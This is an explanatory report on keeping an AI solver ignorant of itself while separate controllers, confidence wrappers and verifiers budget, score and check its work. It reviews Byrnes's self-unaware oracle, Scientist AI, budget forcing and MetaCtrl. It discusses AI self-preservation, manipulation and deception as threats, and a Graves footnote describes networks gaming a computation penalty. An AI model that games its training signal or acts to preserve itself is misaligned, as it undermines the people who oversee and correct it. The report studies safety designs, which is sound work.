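# Putting Calibration, Budgeting and Error Checking Outside the Solver: Can an AI Solver Stay Ignorant of Itself?

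## A solver that knows nothing of itself, and the parts around it

Solving a problem takes two kinds of work. One is working on the problem itself, such as doing the algebra, searching for a proof or writing code. The other is keeping track, which includes judging how likely an answer is to be right, deciding when to stop, and catching mistakes. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's AI assistants, mostly do both in the same network at the same time. Some proposals for safer AI separate these two kinds of work, so that a solver produces candidate answers while other parts do the monitoring and steering. In the strictest version, the solver is self-ignorant, meaning that it has no self-model. A self-model is information that a system holds about itself (its abilities, state or existence) and uses. Safety researchers find self-ignorance attractive because several of the behaviours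 they fear most, such as resisting shutdown, seem to need a system that represents itself.

A controller outside the solver reads each problem and sets a reasoning budget, the amount of computation the solver may spend on it. Engineers usually count that budget in tokens, the word pieces in which a language model reads and writes. The solver works until it finishes or the budget runs out. A confidence wrapper then gives the answer a score, say 0.35, that estimates the chance it is right. The score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 35 in 100 of the answers that score 0.35 should turn out right. If the score falls below some threshold, an abstention gate withholds the answer. A verifier checks the answer itself, step by step if necessary. A formal verifier does this by fixed logical rules, as a proof checker does when it accepts or rejects a proof written in a formal language.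 The solver does not need to receive the budget, the score or the verdict.

Engineers built most working controllers, wrappers and verifiers to raise accuracy or cut costs, and seldom aimed to keep the solver ignorant of itself. So there is plenty of evidence about how well these parts work, but much less about whether they make a self-ignorant solver possible.

### A thousand problems

In an invented example, a solver that always spends its whole budget attempts 1,000 maths problems, 600 easy and 400 hard.

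| Budget per problem | Easy problems right (of 600) | Hard problems right (of 400) | Total right | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 540 (90%) | 80 (20%) | 620 | 1 million |
| 8,000 tokens | 540 (90%) | 200 (50%) | 740 | 8 million |

The larger budget uses 7 million more tokens and produces 120 more correct answers, all on hard problems. Of those extra tokens, 4.2 million go to easy problems and add no correct answers, and a controller exists to prevent this waste. At the smaller budget the solver gets 380 problems wrong, 60 easy and 320 hard, and a wrapper or a verifier should stop these answers. "Easy" and "hard" describe this solver's record, so the line would fall elsewhere for a stronger solver, and problems don't come labeled.

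Psychologists had terms for this division of labour well before anyone applied them to language models. *Metamemory* (1990), a paper by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens on how people judge and manage their own memory, distinguishes an object level from a meta level. A student memorising French vocabulary is working at the object level, while the student's sense that one word has not stuck belongs to the meta level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, as when the student notices that the word has not stuck. Control runs in the other direction, as when the student decides to study the word again or give up for the night. Control returns no information, so a meta level that only issued instructions would have no information about the object level's state. Nelson and Narens also held that the meta level contains an imperfect model of the object level.

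In a person, one mind handles both levels, so the meta level's model of the object level is a self-model. The arrangement above splits the levels between programs, with the solver alone handling the object level and the controller, wrapper and verifier sharing the meta level.

### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post he labelled preliminary brainstorming, the safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2019) proposed building one by training a system to predict hidden pieces of a vast body of data, such as everything on the internet. The system would form a model of the world as it learned. Byrnes called such a system self-unaware if its world model does not contain the system, any part of it, or its consequences as "specially-flagged entities".

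The key word is "flagged". Suppose the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may well learn from news stories that there is an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but its world model treats that project like any other because no entry is marked "this is me". Byrnes, borrowing from Hume, argued that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective, just as nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

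Users would question the oracle by asking for predictions. In Byrnes's example, they ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone finds a cure for cancer within ten years. The output might describe a university scientist combining two particular therapies, and people would then try that combination.

Byrnes argued that a system with no knowledge that it is a physical computation could not engage in manipulation, deception or self-preservation. To preserve itself, a system must act so that this particular computation keeps running, and to manipulate, it must choose an output for its effect on whoever reads it. It can plan neither if its world model contains no link between its own outputs and the rest of the world. He saw lesser dangers. The described cure might also start a plague that the scenario leaves out as an irrelevant detail, though he thought follow-up questions would reveal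 this. Repeated use is trickier. Once newspapers have covered the oracle in Mexico, a question about Alzheimer's disease might return a scenario in which scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. The answer would then depend on how the world model represents that oracle from outside, and if it mistakenly represents a manipulative one, the answer could be manipulative too. Byrnes thought this very unlikely, and suggested asking for a cure found by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

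Byrnes later withdrew two of his own examples of self-unaware systems. The first was any deterministic computation, which he had offered because a computable function gives the same answer wherever it runs. But a commenter pointed out that a traditional reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards for the results of its actions, can also be a deterministic program, and Byrnes had used such an agent as his model case of a self-aware system. The second was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method that weighs every computable way of predicting the data and favours the shortest. Byrnes had been sure that its world model would never contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". He corrected this by noting that the hypercomputer chooses a predictive algorithm, and that whether the chosen algorithm is self-unaware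 is "not so obvious".

That footnote's point applies to every trained network. Engineers write and understand the training procedure, which plainly has no self-model, but nobody writes the network it produces.

The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of agency, but the main objection was that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a given system qualifies. Training for good prediction may well produce a self-model, because representing oneself as a thing that affects the world often helps in predicting it. One of Byrnes's three candidate designs, an algorithm loosely like the human neocortex, sounded to the commenter like a description of humans, who are self-aware. Byrnes had hoped that engineers could label some variables as world knowledge and others as self-knowledge and formally verify that the two never mix. One can imagine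 doing this for a program with named variables, but a neural network's knowledge is spread over millions or billions of numbers, with no obvious variable to label.

Another commenter suggested a different guarantee, keeping all information about the system out of its data, but doubted that it could work. At a company that sold advertising insights, this person had anonymised customer data to the legal standard and later found that the records still narrowed each customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that keeping the information out would be very hard. He preferred to block self-knowledge at the source, because he thought a system would need both self-knowledge and knowledge of what follows from it to be dangerous.

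One can also object to the safety argument itself, because evolution has no model of itself and yet produces things that protect themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied by distinguishing self-preservation that arises by chance, by selection (as in bacteria) and by foresight, and he put his oracle in the first, harmless class. It is not clear that it would stay there. One reader observed that if many such oracles existed, those whose answers happened to favour their own continuation would be the ones still running years later, even if none of them represented itself. This objection seems to me to hold, though it describes slow drift rather than the scheming that worried Byrnes most.

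### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea in a much more elaborate form. It proposed a system called Scientist AI that explains the world but does not act in it. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the data. Its inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. The paper treats agency as resting on intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. The design keeps intelligence, limits affordances to outputting probabilities, and aims to eliminate goals.

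The paper says in one place that Scientist AI "has no situational awareness", but elsewhere makes the narrower claim that it has no "built-in situational awareness". On the paper's account, situational awareness arises when a system has observations of its own place in the world, a persistent state, and enough short-term memory to reason with both. The design targets the persistent state. Each query goes to a "fresh instance" with no memory of other queries, and identical queries give the same result. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of the question. They propose leaving any mention of the AI out of the question or, where that is impossible, stipulating a hypothetical world in which the AI is cut off from everything else. They also warn that a user could create situational awareness by feeding the system's outputs and new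 observations back into it.

The argument supports the claim that Scientist AI has "no built-in" self-knowledge better than the claim that it has none. Statelessness limits what the machine carries from query to query, but not what training has stored in the weights, the learned numbers of the network. A good model of a world that contains Scientist AI would presumably include a description of Scientist AI. The same problem arises with Byrnes's supercomputer in Mexico. A comment under the LessWrong announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that the system might be unsure which thing in the world it is, but that a powerful enough one is "pretty likely to hypothesise about itself". A separate critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, counts the idea of an AI that predicts the world and cannot model itself among the proposal's "philosophically difficult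 claims". The 2025 argument can rely on the weaker claim that the system has no lasting state and no goals.

The same paper also proposes training Scientist AI to "learn how much to trust its own outputs". Some of its uncertainty is about the world and comes from too little data, and some is about the network's own errors and comes from too little computation. For the second kind, the paper suggests putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and setting a more cautious threshold for action where the intervals are wide. The design would thus avoid situational awareness but still hold detailed information about its own reliability.

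Two restatements from 2026 rely less on ignorance and more on disinterest. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes an estimator of probabilities that must understand the consequences of actions, "including the consequences of its own estimates". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets its Predictor forecast the effects of its own published outputs, but forbids any training signal that depends on those effects. Under this approach, called consequence-invariant training, the dataset and the prior (the starting probabilities) are fixed, and developers may not choose among saved versions of the network by how well each did after release. The design keeps statelessness as a further mitigation.

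The 2026 paper proves that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. A Predictor is dangerous if, even behind a safety filter, it would cause a harmful event with a probability above a set threshold. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks at any one level of training loss, and C measures how far training can raise that share. The paper predicts that R will be tiny because the harms it considers require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which random networks almost never produce. It predicts that C will be small because nothing in training rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its outputs. So far, both predictions rest on argument rather than measurement, and the paper gives requirements for its data pipeline but no finished algorithm. It also acknowledges that the weights could in principle hide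 an optimiser whose beliefs are never expressed in words.

Scientist AI also assigns roles differently from a design that keeps the solver ignorant of itself and puts that knowledge in the parts around it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, some of which may be misleading or self-serving, and an estimator that judges them. In this report's terms, the generator is the solver and the estimator is the verifier, and the verifier, not the solver, has to be neutral. The generator gets more freedom because nothing it produces takes effect without the estimator's approval.

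### What the solver may lack, and what may separate it

Byrnes wanted a system with no "me" in its world model, while Bengio and colleagues want one that can gauge its own errors and has no stake in the outcome. "Self-ignorant" could describe either, so it helps to specify what the system lacks.

A solver might lack information about its own reliability. To have such information, it needs some internal state that differs between the problems it will get right and those it will get wrong. For example, at 1,000 tokens each, the solver gets 80 of the 400 hard problems right and 320 wrong. If a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activations, could tell the two groups apart, then the solver has the information, whether or not it uses it. Several experiments suggest that ordinary language models do have some information of this kind.

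A solver can carry that information without using it. It uses the information when its behaviour depends on it, for example when it stops early on an easy problem, starts over on a hard one, or declines to answer. The natural test is to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. Because a self-model is information that the system uses, a solver that carries the information but never uses it still counts as self-ignorant. This classification is a little uncomfortable, since a small amount of further training may be enough to connect the information to the solver's behaviour.

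A solver can also have a concept of itself as the thing the information describes. Without that concept, its weights could still encode "this model gets 20% of hard problems right at 1,000 tokens" as a fact about some model, with nothing linking the fact to the computation now running. Byrnes's definition covers only this link. The link can be missing even when a system has the information and uses it. A chess program that searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing uses information about its own progress but has no concept of itself. The reverse also happens when a chatbot correctly reports its own name but is very bad at judging its answers.

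The difference between a solver's concept of itself and its information about itself matters for the safety case. Plans for self-preservation or manipulation need the concept, while wasted tokens and overconfident answers involve the information and how the solver uses it. Taken alone, Byrnes's argument therefore gives no reason to withhold information about reliability from a solver, unless that information makes the concept easier to acquire.

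The separation between the solver and the parts around it can also mean several things. One is that the controller, the wrapper and the verifier share no learned weights with the solver. A second copy of the solver used as a verifier fails this condition even if it runs on a different machine, and it is likely to share the solver's blind spots.

Another is that the solver shares no training signal with the outer parts, so nothing they compute changes its weights. A frozen solver, whose weights stay fixed while the parts around it are trained, fully meets this condition. A solver rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its answer does not, even if the two are separate programs, because training can build in whatever helps the solver predict the verdict. Consequence-invariant training is a related but stricter condition, since it also bars signals from the outside world.

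The last condition is that no message tells the solver about itself. While it works, its input doesn't include its remaining budget, a confidence score or a record of past failures. This is the easiest of the three conditions to check, since engineers can read the input, and the easiest to break by accident. A common retry loop pairs a frozen solver with a separate verifier and, after a failed check, adds a line to the prompt saying that the previous answer was wrong. The solver and verifier have separate weights and no training signal passes between them, but for the rest of that problem the solver's input includes a fact about its own performance.

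## Reasoning budgets set from outside the solver

In the thousand-problem example, a controller can beat both uniform budgets by giving 1,000 tokens to each easy problem and 8,000 to each hard one. The solver uses 0.6 million tokens on the easy problems and 3.2 million on the hard ones, and gets 740 right.

| Rule | Right answers | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens for every problem | 620 | 1.0 million |
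| 8,000 tokens for every problem | 740 | 8.0 million |
| 1,000 for easy problems, 8,000 for hard ones | 740 | 3.8 million |

The last row assumes that the controller sorts the problems perfectly. Real controllers have less information, and the main methods differ in how much they need.

### What the controller needs to know

A fixed cap needs only a token counter. Engineers choose one limit for all problems, and a program stops the solver when it reaches it. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens produces 120 more correct answers and uses about 58,000 tokens for each. A controller that raises the cap only for the hard problems uses about 23,000 tokens per additional correct answer.

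To predict a budget from the question, a controller must estimate how hard the problem will be for this particular solver before the solver has written anything. Suppose it mislabels one problem in ten, so that 60 easy problems get 8,000 tokens and 40 hard ones get 1,000. The oversized budgets waste 420,000 tokens. The undersized ones save 280,000 tokens but lose 12 correct answers. The total is 728 correct answers for 3.94 million tokens. TALE, a real method of this kind, estimates a token budget for each question and puts it in the prompt. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) used TALE as a comparison for its own controller. With the open model Qwen3-8B as the solver, TALE shortened the output by 26.0%, but average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 67.0% to 65.0%.

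A stopping rule uses a signal to decide when to stop the solver during its work. Suppose a perfect signal shows, after 1,000 tokens, whether the solver already has the right answer, and that any answer right at 1,000 tokens would still be right at 8,000. The rule stops 620 problems at 1,000 tokens and lets the other 380 run to 8,000, for 740 right answers and 3.66 million tokens. That is slightly fewer tokens than sorting by difficulty uses, even though the rule has no information about difficulty. Compared with sorting, it saves 7,000 tokens on each of the 80 hard problems that the solver gets right early, and uses 7,000 more on each of the 60 easy ones that the solver never gets right.

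Real signals are much noisier. Dynasor, also in the comparison, checks the partial reasoning at regular intervals and stops once successive intermediate answers agree. DEER stops when the model's confidence in an intermediate answer is high enough. ASAG combines the model's confidence with a measure of its attention (how it spreads weight over earlier words). Dynasor's signal is visible in the answers, but DEER and ASAG use numbers from inside the solver, so their controllers partly read the solver's own state.

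A learned controller reads the reasoning as it is generated and judges whether continuing will help. In principle, this approach could save the most tokens. If a controller could tell at 1,000 tokens which 120 hard problems a longer run would solve, it would need only 1.84 million tokens to reach 740. No controller will manage this, since it would have to foresee how each attempt turns out, but the gap between 3.66 and 1.84 million tokens shows why people try to train one.

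### From a halting unit to budget forcing

In early work on fitting computation to the problem, the network itself set the amount of computation. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) used networks that read an input piece by piece and carry an internal state from one piece to the next. The method lets the network repeat its computation on a piece before moving on. After each repetition, an extra output called the halting unit converts the network's current state into a number between 0 and 1. The network moves to the next piece when these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

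Suppose the halting unit gives 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.4. The running total passes 0.99 at the third repetition, so the network stops there. Its output is a weighted average of the three intermediate outputs, with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the last being whatever remains to make 1. Nothing so far discourages long computation, and Graves noted that a network without a limit would go on for as long as possible. He therefore added a cost to the training loss:

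total loss = prediction loss + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost of a piece is the number of repetitions plus the remainder, here 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The parameter τ sets how heavily computation time is penalized.

One of Graves's tests gave the network a list of 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and asked whether the count of ones was odd. Without the halting unit, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the unit and τ at 0.03 or below, its average error was under 5%. The results depended heavily on τ, and he had no principled way to choose it unless someone could put time and error on a common scale, such as money.

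This network is not self-ignorant, even in the modest sense of lacking information about its own progress. The halting unit reads the network's state, and training adjusts the two together. The state therefore comes to carry information about how close the computation is to finishing, and the network uses that information to stop. Graves also added a flag that marks whether each input is new or a repeat of the previous one.

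A footnote in the paper shows what can go wrong when the same training shapes both a network's computation and the measure of how much computation it uses. An alternative design penalized the network for its *expected* number of repetitions. Training then produced networks that set the first halting number just below the threshold and the following ones to zero, and halted many repetitions later. Nearly all the probability was on the first repetition, so the penalty was small. The later output got little weight in the average, but the networks made its values so large that it dominated anyway. A frozen solver can't learn to exploit an outside controller in this way.

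Budget forcing works on the text a model produces and leaves the network unchanged. Current reasoning models write out their reasoning, then a special marker that ends it, then the answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used that marker to control the length of the reasoning. To shorten it, a program adds the marker once the token count reaches the limit, and the model then answers. To lengthen it, the program replaces the marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to write it. In their example, the model has counted two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

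The solver was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Budget forcing raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The solver gained 3.0 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, and 0.4 on 500 competition maths problems. The gains flattened out after six forced continuations, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

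These gains are small and don't carry over to every solver. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applied a similar procedure to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, cutting the text at its first sign of finishing, adding "Wait" and restarting, up to 20 times. Over the rounds, the output got longer and accuracy on the same AIME fell. The weakness is built into the method, because the program inserts "Wait" every time the solver tries to stop, with no information about whether the answer it is reopening was right. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes an exact-budget version with the same weakness, which adds "Wait" until the reasoning reaches a preset length and only then lets the solver stop.

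### MetaCtrl, a controller that reads along

MetaCtrl is an attempt to give the controller that missing information. In training, the solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, and the controller started as a general-purpose 4-billion-parameter model. The solver writes its first step without interruption. After that, generation pauses wherever a paragraph ends with a full stop or a question mark. The controller gets the problem and the reasoning so far, and picks one of four actions. *Continue* adds nothing. *Fast think* inserts a sentence asking for only the essential derivation. *Skip think* asks for the minimum necessary reasoning and then the answer. *Stop think* inserts a sentence that begins "The reasoning is sufficient" and asks for a brief conclusion. The solver then resumes from the resulting text.

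In one case study, the solver had to count the handshakes when each of six witches shakes hands with each of ten sorcerers and nobody else shakes hands. Without the controller, it multiplied six by ten, confirmed the result by counting all possible pairs and subtracting those that don't shake hands, then tried smaller numbers, using 2,479 tokens. With the controller choosing *continue*, *skip think* and *stop think* in turn, it used 409 tokens and gave the same answer, 60.

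Wen and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning on 7,500 maths problems, with eight controlled runs for each problem. A wrong run earns −1, however long it was. A correct run earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, which depends on its length relative to the other correct runs for the same problem:

bonus = 0.5 × (longest correct run − this run) / (longest correct run − shortest correct run)

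Suppose four of the eight runs are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. They receive rewards of 1.5, 1.375, 1.25 and 1.0. A wrong run of 300 tokens receives −1, because a run is rewarded for being short only if it is correct. Training compares each run's reward with the group average and makes the actions in above-average runs more likely.

Solver text and controller actions alternate in a single sequence. Wen and colleagues compute the training loss only on the words that name the controller's actions, so training cannot push the controller to imitate the solver's mathematics.

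According to the paper, this reward encourages efficiency without trading away correctness. That holds for any single run but not on average. A controller whose runs are always right but always the longest in the group earns 1.0 per problem. So does one whose runs are always the shortest but right only 80% of the time (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0). Raising the maximum bonus from 0.5 to 1 lowers the break-even accuracy to two thirds. In the paper's test of that setting, the controller cut more tokens, but accuracy on the 500 maths problems (MATH-500) fell to 82.0%, below the 85.2% that the solver gets with no controller.

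With the chosen setting, the training solver's average accuracy over four maths and science benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 59.0%, and output tokens fell by 47.3%, including the controller's own. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, from 32.8% to 42.4%. The same controller was then attached, without further training, to solvers it had not been trained with, and was compared with the other methods on Qwen3-14B.

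| Control applied to Qwen3-14B | How it limits reasoning | Average accuracy | Output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solver stops by itself | 71.0% | – |
| NoThinking | Prompt tells the solver to skip its reasoning | 54.7% | 50.7% |
| TALE | Predicts a budget from the question | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Dynasor | Stops when successive answers agree | 71.6% | 13.5% |
| DEER | Stops when an answer has high confidence | 72.7% | 25.2% |
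| ASAG | Uses confidence and attention | 74.0% | 26.9% |
| ACTS | Learned controller with a preset token budget | 66.5% | 39.5% |
| MetaCtrl | Learned controller without a preset budget | 74.1% | 53.7% |

MetaCtrl and ASAG are equally accurate, but MetaCtrl saves twice as much. The comparison is imperfect because Wen and colleagues took most of the results for competing methods from earlier papers. They ran ACTS themselves with budgets they chose, and larger budgets might have helped it.

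The tables do not quite support the abstract's claim of consistent accuracy gains. On the largest solver, a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy went from 62.3% to 62.1%, and AIME accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.7%. The AIME drop is one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the training solver's gain of two AIME problems is also weak evidence of benefit. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama solver, the AIME score stayed at 40.0%. The token savings are much more solid, ranging from 29% to 72% across all solvers and benchmarks. Time per problem also fell by about half or more when the solver and controller shared one graphics processor.

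The controller's results also depend heavily on its reward setting and its timing. Of the five reward settings tried, only the chosen one beat the uncontrolled solver on all five benchmarks in that test. On AIME, the other four scored between 30.7% and 44.0%, against 50.0% with no controller. If the setting was chosen using these same scores, the headline figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Pausing every 300 tokens instead of at the ends of paragraphs made GPQA answers less accurate and almost three times as long as with no controller.

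Wen and colleagues also tested large general-purpose models as controllers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna lowered the solver's score from 85.2% to 76.4% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 30.0% on AIME. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, did best among the large models but still trailed the 4-billion-parameter MetaCtrl on every benchmark. Several of the large models told the solver to hurry on difficult problems. MetaCtrl made the same mistake before training, choosing *fast think* at 86.9% of the pauses on the hardest maths problems and *continue* at 0.6%. After training, it chose *continue* at 77.2% of them. A model can evidently be good at mathematics without being able to judge when a weaker solver's reasoning is still making progress, which a controller needs to do. MetaCtrl learned to do this from the outcomes of one solver's runs, and what it learned also worked on other solvers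 of similar size.

### Meta's controller for long runs

MetaCtrl steers a single stretch of reasoning. An agent that works on a task for hundreds of model calls must also make other decisions, such as whether to repair an earlier attempt or start a new one. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives these decisions to a separate controller. The solvers, which the paper calls workers, attempt the task, check each other's results or repair them. A shared memory stores everything they produce. The budget is a number of model calls, including the controller's own.

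The controller works in cycles of four stages. In *Assess*, it reads the new results and updates a short written account of the run. In a proof task, this account might record that the main argument looks sound but that one lemma is unverified. In *Propose*, it lists possible next steps, such as checking that lemma or trying a different approach. In *Evaluate*, it chooses among these steps based on their merits and the remaining budget. In *Dispatch*, it writes the workers' instructions and selects which earlier results they get. The controller can also stop and submit any result already in memory, but it cannot write an answer itself.

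Only *evaluate* receives the budget. Dahal and colleagues withheld it from *propose* so that a good idea would be listed even if it needed a lot of computation. *Evaluate* is prompted to weigh each proposal and rate it as high, medium or low value, but it makes no numerical estimate of what more computation is worth.

The Direct Control Agent, built for comparison, has the same workers, tools and nominal budget, but it chooses each action in one call, with the whole history of the run in its input. Both were tested on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. With GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,200 calls, the four-stage controller scored 71.5%, direct control 63.7%, and Codex, OpenAI's own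 coding agent, 58.0%. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the scores were much closer, at 67.2% for the four-stage controller, 65.3% for direct control and 65.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The four-stage controller outperformed direct control in all 12 pairings of three models with four benchmarks.

With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control and the four-stage controller had the same budget of 1,200 calls, but direct control stopped after using about 18% of it, while the four-stage controller used around 90% or more. Part of the four-stage controller's 7.8-point lead may therefore come from making more calls. Dahal and colleagues respond with the Opus results. As the budget grew from 400 calls to 1,200, direct control with Opus roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. More calls alone did not help much, at least for that model. The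 experiments also changed the stages, the short written account and the access to memory all at once, so they can't show which change produced the lead.

At small budgets, the extra control lowered scores. With 400 calls, the four-stage controller with Opus scored 56.6%, against 62.7% for direct control, and with GPT-5.5 it was slightly behind. Each cycle uses at least four calls on deliberation before any worker starts. On the paper's reasoning benchmarks, where a worker is a single call and the smallest budget is 25 calls, a controller that sends out four workers per cycle would complete three cycles and use half its calls on control. The four-stage controller also did worse than direct control on a set of chess problems, and the authors' first look at the runs suggests that repeated reconsideration had unsettled answers that were already correct.

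Whether this counts as outside control depends on what the controller is. The paper names one underlying model for each system, trains neither controller for the task and mentions no separate model for control, so the controller and the workers are the same network with different prompts and inputs. They differ in context but share weights, whereas MetaCtrl's controller has separate weights. The paper itself describes the system as "judging its own answers", which is why it uses a term from research on human self-monitoring for its measure of how well the system ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

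Separating the judge's context from the solver's still made a difference. Each worker must rate its own confidence at the end of its answer. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult proofs, those ratings put a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The *assess* stage, in which the same model reads the same proofs afresh, did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and nearly absent for GPT-5.5 on one benchmark, so the effect is not general. Still, it suggests that some of the benefit of an outside judge comes from a fresh reading and does not require a different network.

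### What reaches the solver

Of the ways to enforce a budget, a hard cut gives the solver the least information it can use. If a program halts the solver and takes whatever answer already exists, the solver does no further work that the information could affect. The cut in *s1* reveals nearly as little. The program adds the marker that the solver would have written anyway, and the solver goes on to its answer. The only sign of the cut is that the reasoning breaks off in an odd place, from which a very capable solver might infer that something had interrupted it.

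Inserted text, by contrast, can carry information about the solver's own processing. The program inserts "Wait" only when the solver tries to stop, so the word always marks the same event. MetaCtrl's "The reasoning is sufficient" is a claim about how far the solver has got, inserted by a controller that has learned from thousands of outcomes when to make it. In the handshake problem, the controller inserted this sentence before the solver had multiplied six by ten. Nothing in the text marks the sentence as coming from outside, so it appears to the solver as part of its own reasoning.

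In the solvers and benchmarks that Wen and colleagues examined, the controller inserted such a message at between 13.2% and 38.1% of the pauses. If a run has six pauses and the chance of a message at each is 24%, a typical rate for MATH-500, about four runs in five contain at least one. So although MetaCtrl has separate weights and a frozen solver, it breaks the condition that the solver receives no message about itself.

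TALE puts the solver's budget in the prompt before it starts. In Dahal and colleagues' experiments, the Direct Control Agent gets a running total after every tenth of its budget and, when nine tenths are gone, a message that begins "FINISH NOW". The workers get neither, since their prompt has no place for the budget. Their prompt does ask for a confidence rating and warns that overrating unverified work wastes computation later, so the design requires self-assessment that a self-ignorant solver could not provide.

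"Budget is nearly exhausted" is a more worrying message for safety than "The reasoning is sufficient." The latter describes a piece of mathematics, and a solver can act on it with no concept of itself as the reasoner. The budget message is about the end of the run. That is far from a plan for self-preservation, but it is the kind of fact such a plan would start from, and there's little reason to put it in a solver's input when a program can stop the run.

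An outside controller may lose little by not sending the solver messages. Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with prompts that stated a limit in tokens, a limit in steps, or just a request to think briefly or at length. They reported that forcing gave the best results as the budget grew, with perfect control over length. A version of MetaCtrl could work without messages if its controller read the reasoning and could only let it continue or cut it off, but Wen and colleagues did not test one. Their variants change the timing, the list of actions, the reward and the size of the controller, but all of them keep the inserted sentences. The closest comparison is with DEER, which stops the solver early based on a confidence signal. It saved 25.2% of the output on Qwen3-14B, against 53.7% for MetaCtrl, with accuracy 1.4 points lower. But DEER also uses a much simpler rule for deciding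 when to stop, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the lack of messages.

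## Confidence scores and abstention added after training

A confidence wrapper scores the solver's finished answer, and an abstention gate can use that score to decide whether to withhold the answer. Unlike a controller, the wrapper doesn't change how the solver works. Engineers fit it after training the solver, using problems with known answers, a process called post-hoc calibration. They mostly do this to make products more reliable, but it also suits a self-ignorant solver because the fitting doesn't change the solver's weights.

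### Calibration and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used the expected calibration error, or ECE, to measure how far a network's confidence is from its actual rate of being right. They sorted a network's answers into 15 bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

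ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. Suppose the solver in the thousand-problem example, working with 1,000 tokens, gives a confidence of 95% on every easy problem and 60% on every hard one. Its accuracy is 90% on the easy problems and 20% on the hard ones, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19.

Most of the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and they tended to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and a large network has the capacity to do so.

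Their best remedy has one parameter. A classifier produces a number called a logit for each possible answer, and a function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T first:

confidence in answer k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a question has four options with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets 83% with T = 1 and 58% with T = 2. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the top option stays the same and so does the network's accuracy. Engineers choose the T that gives the right answers the highest likelihood on held-out examples, which the network did not see in training.

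On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of parameters raised the ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%, because it overfitted the small held-out set. Both methods assume that the held-out examples and the later ones come from the same source.

A language model writing a proof doesn't choose from a short list of options, so a wrapper needs some other score. It can use the probabilities of the words in the answer, the agreement among several attempts, the model's stated confidence, or a probe. The same corrections then apply to that score.

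### When to withhold an answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and silence earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p(1 + c) > c, so the gate should release an answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

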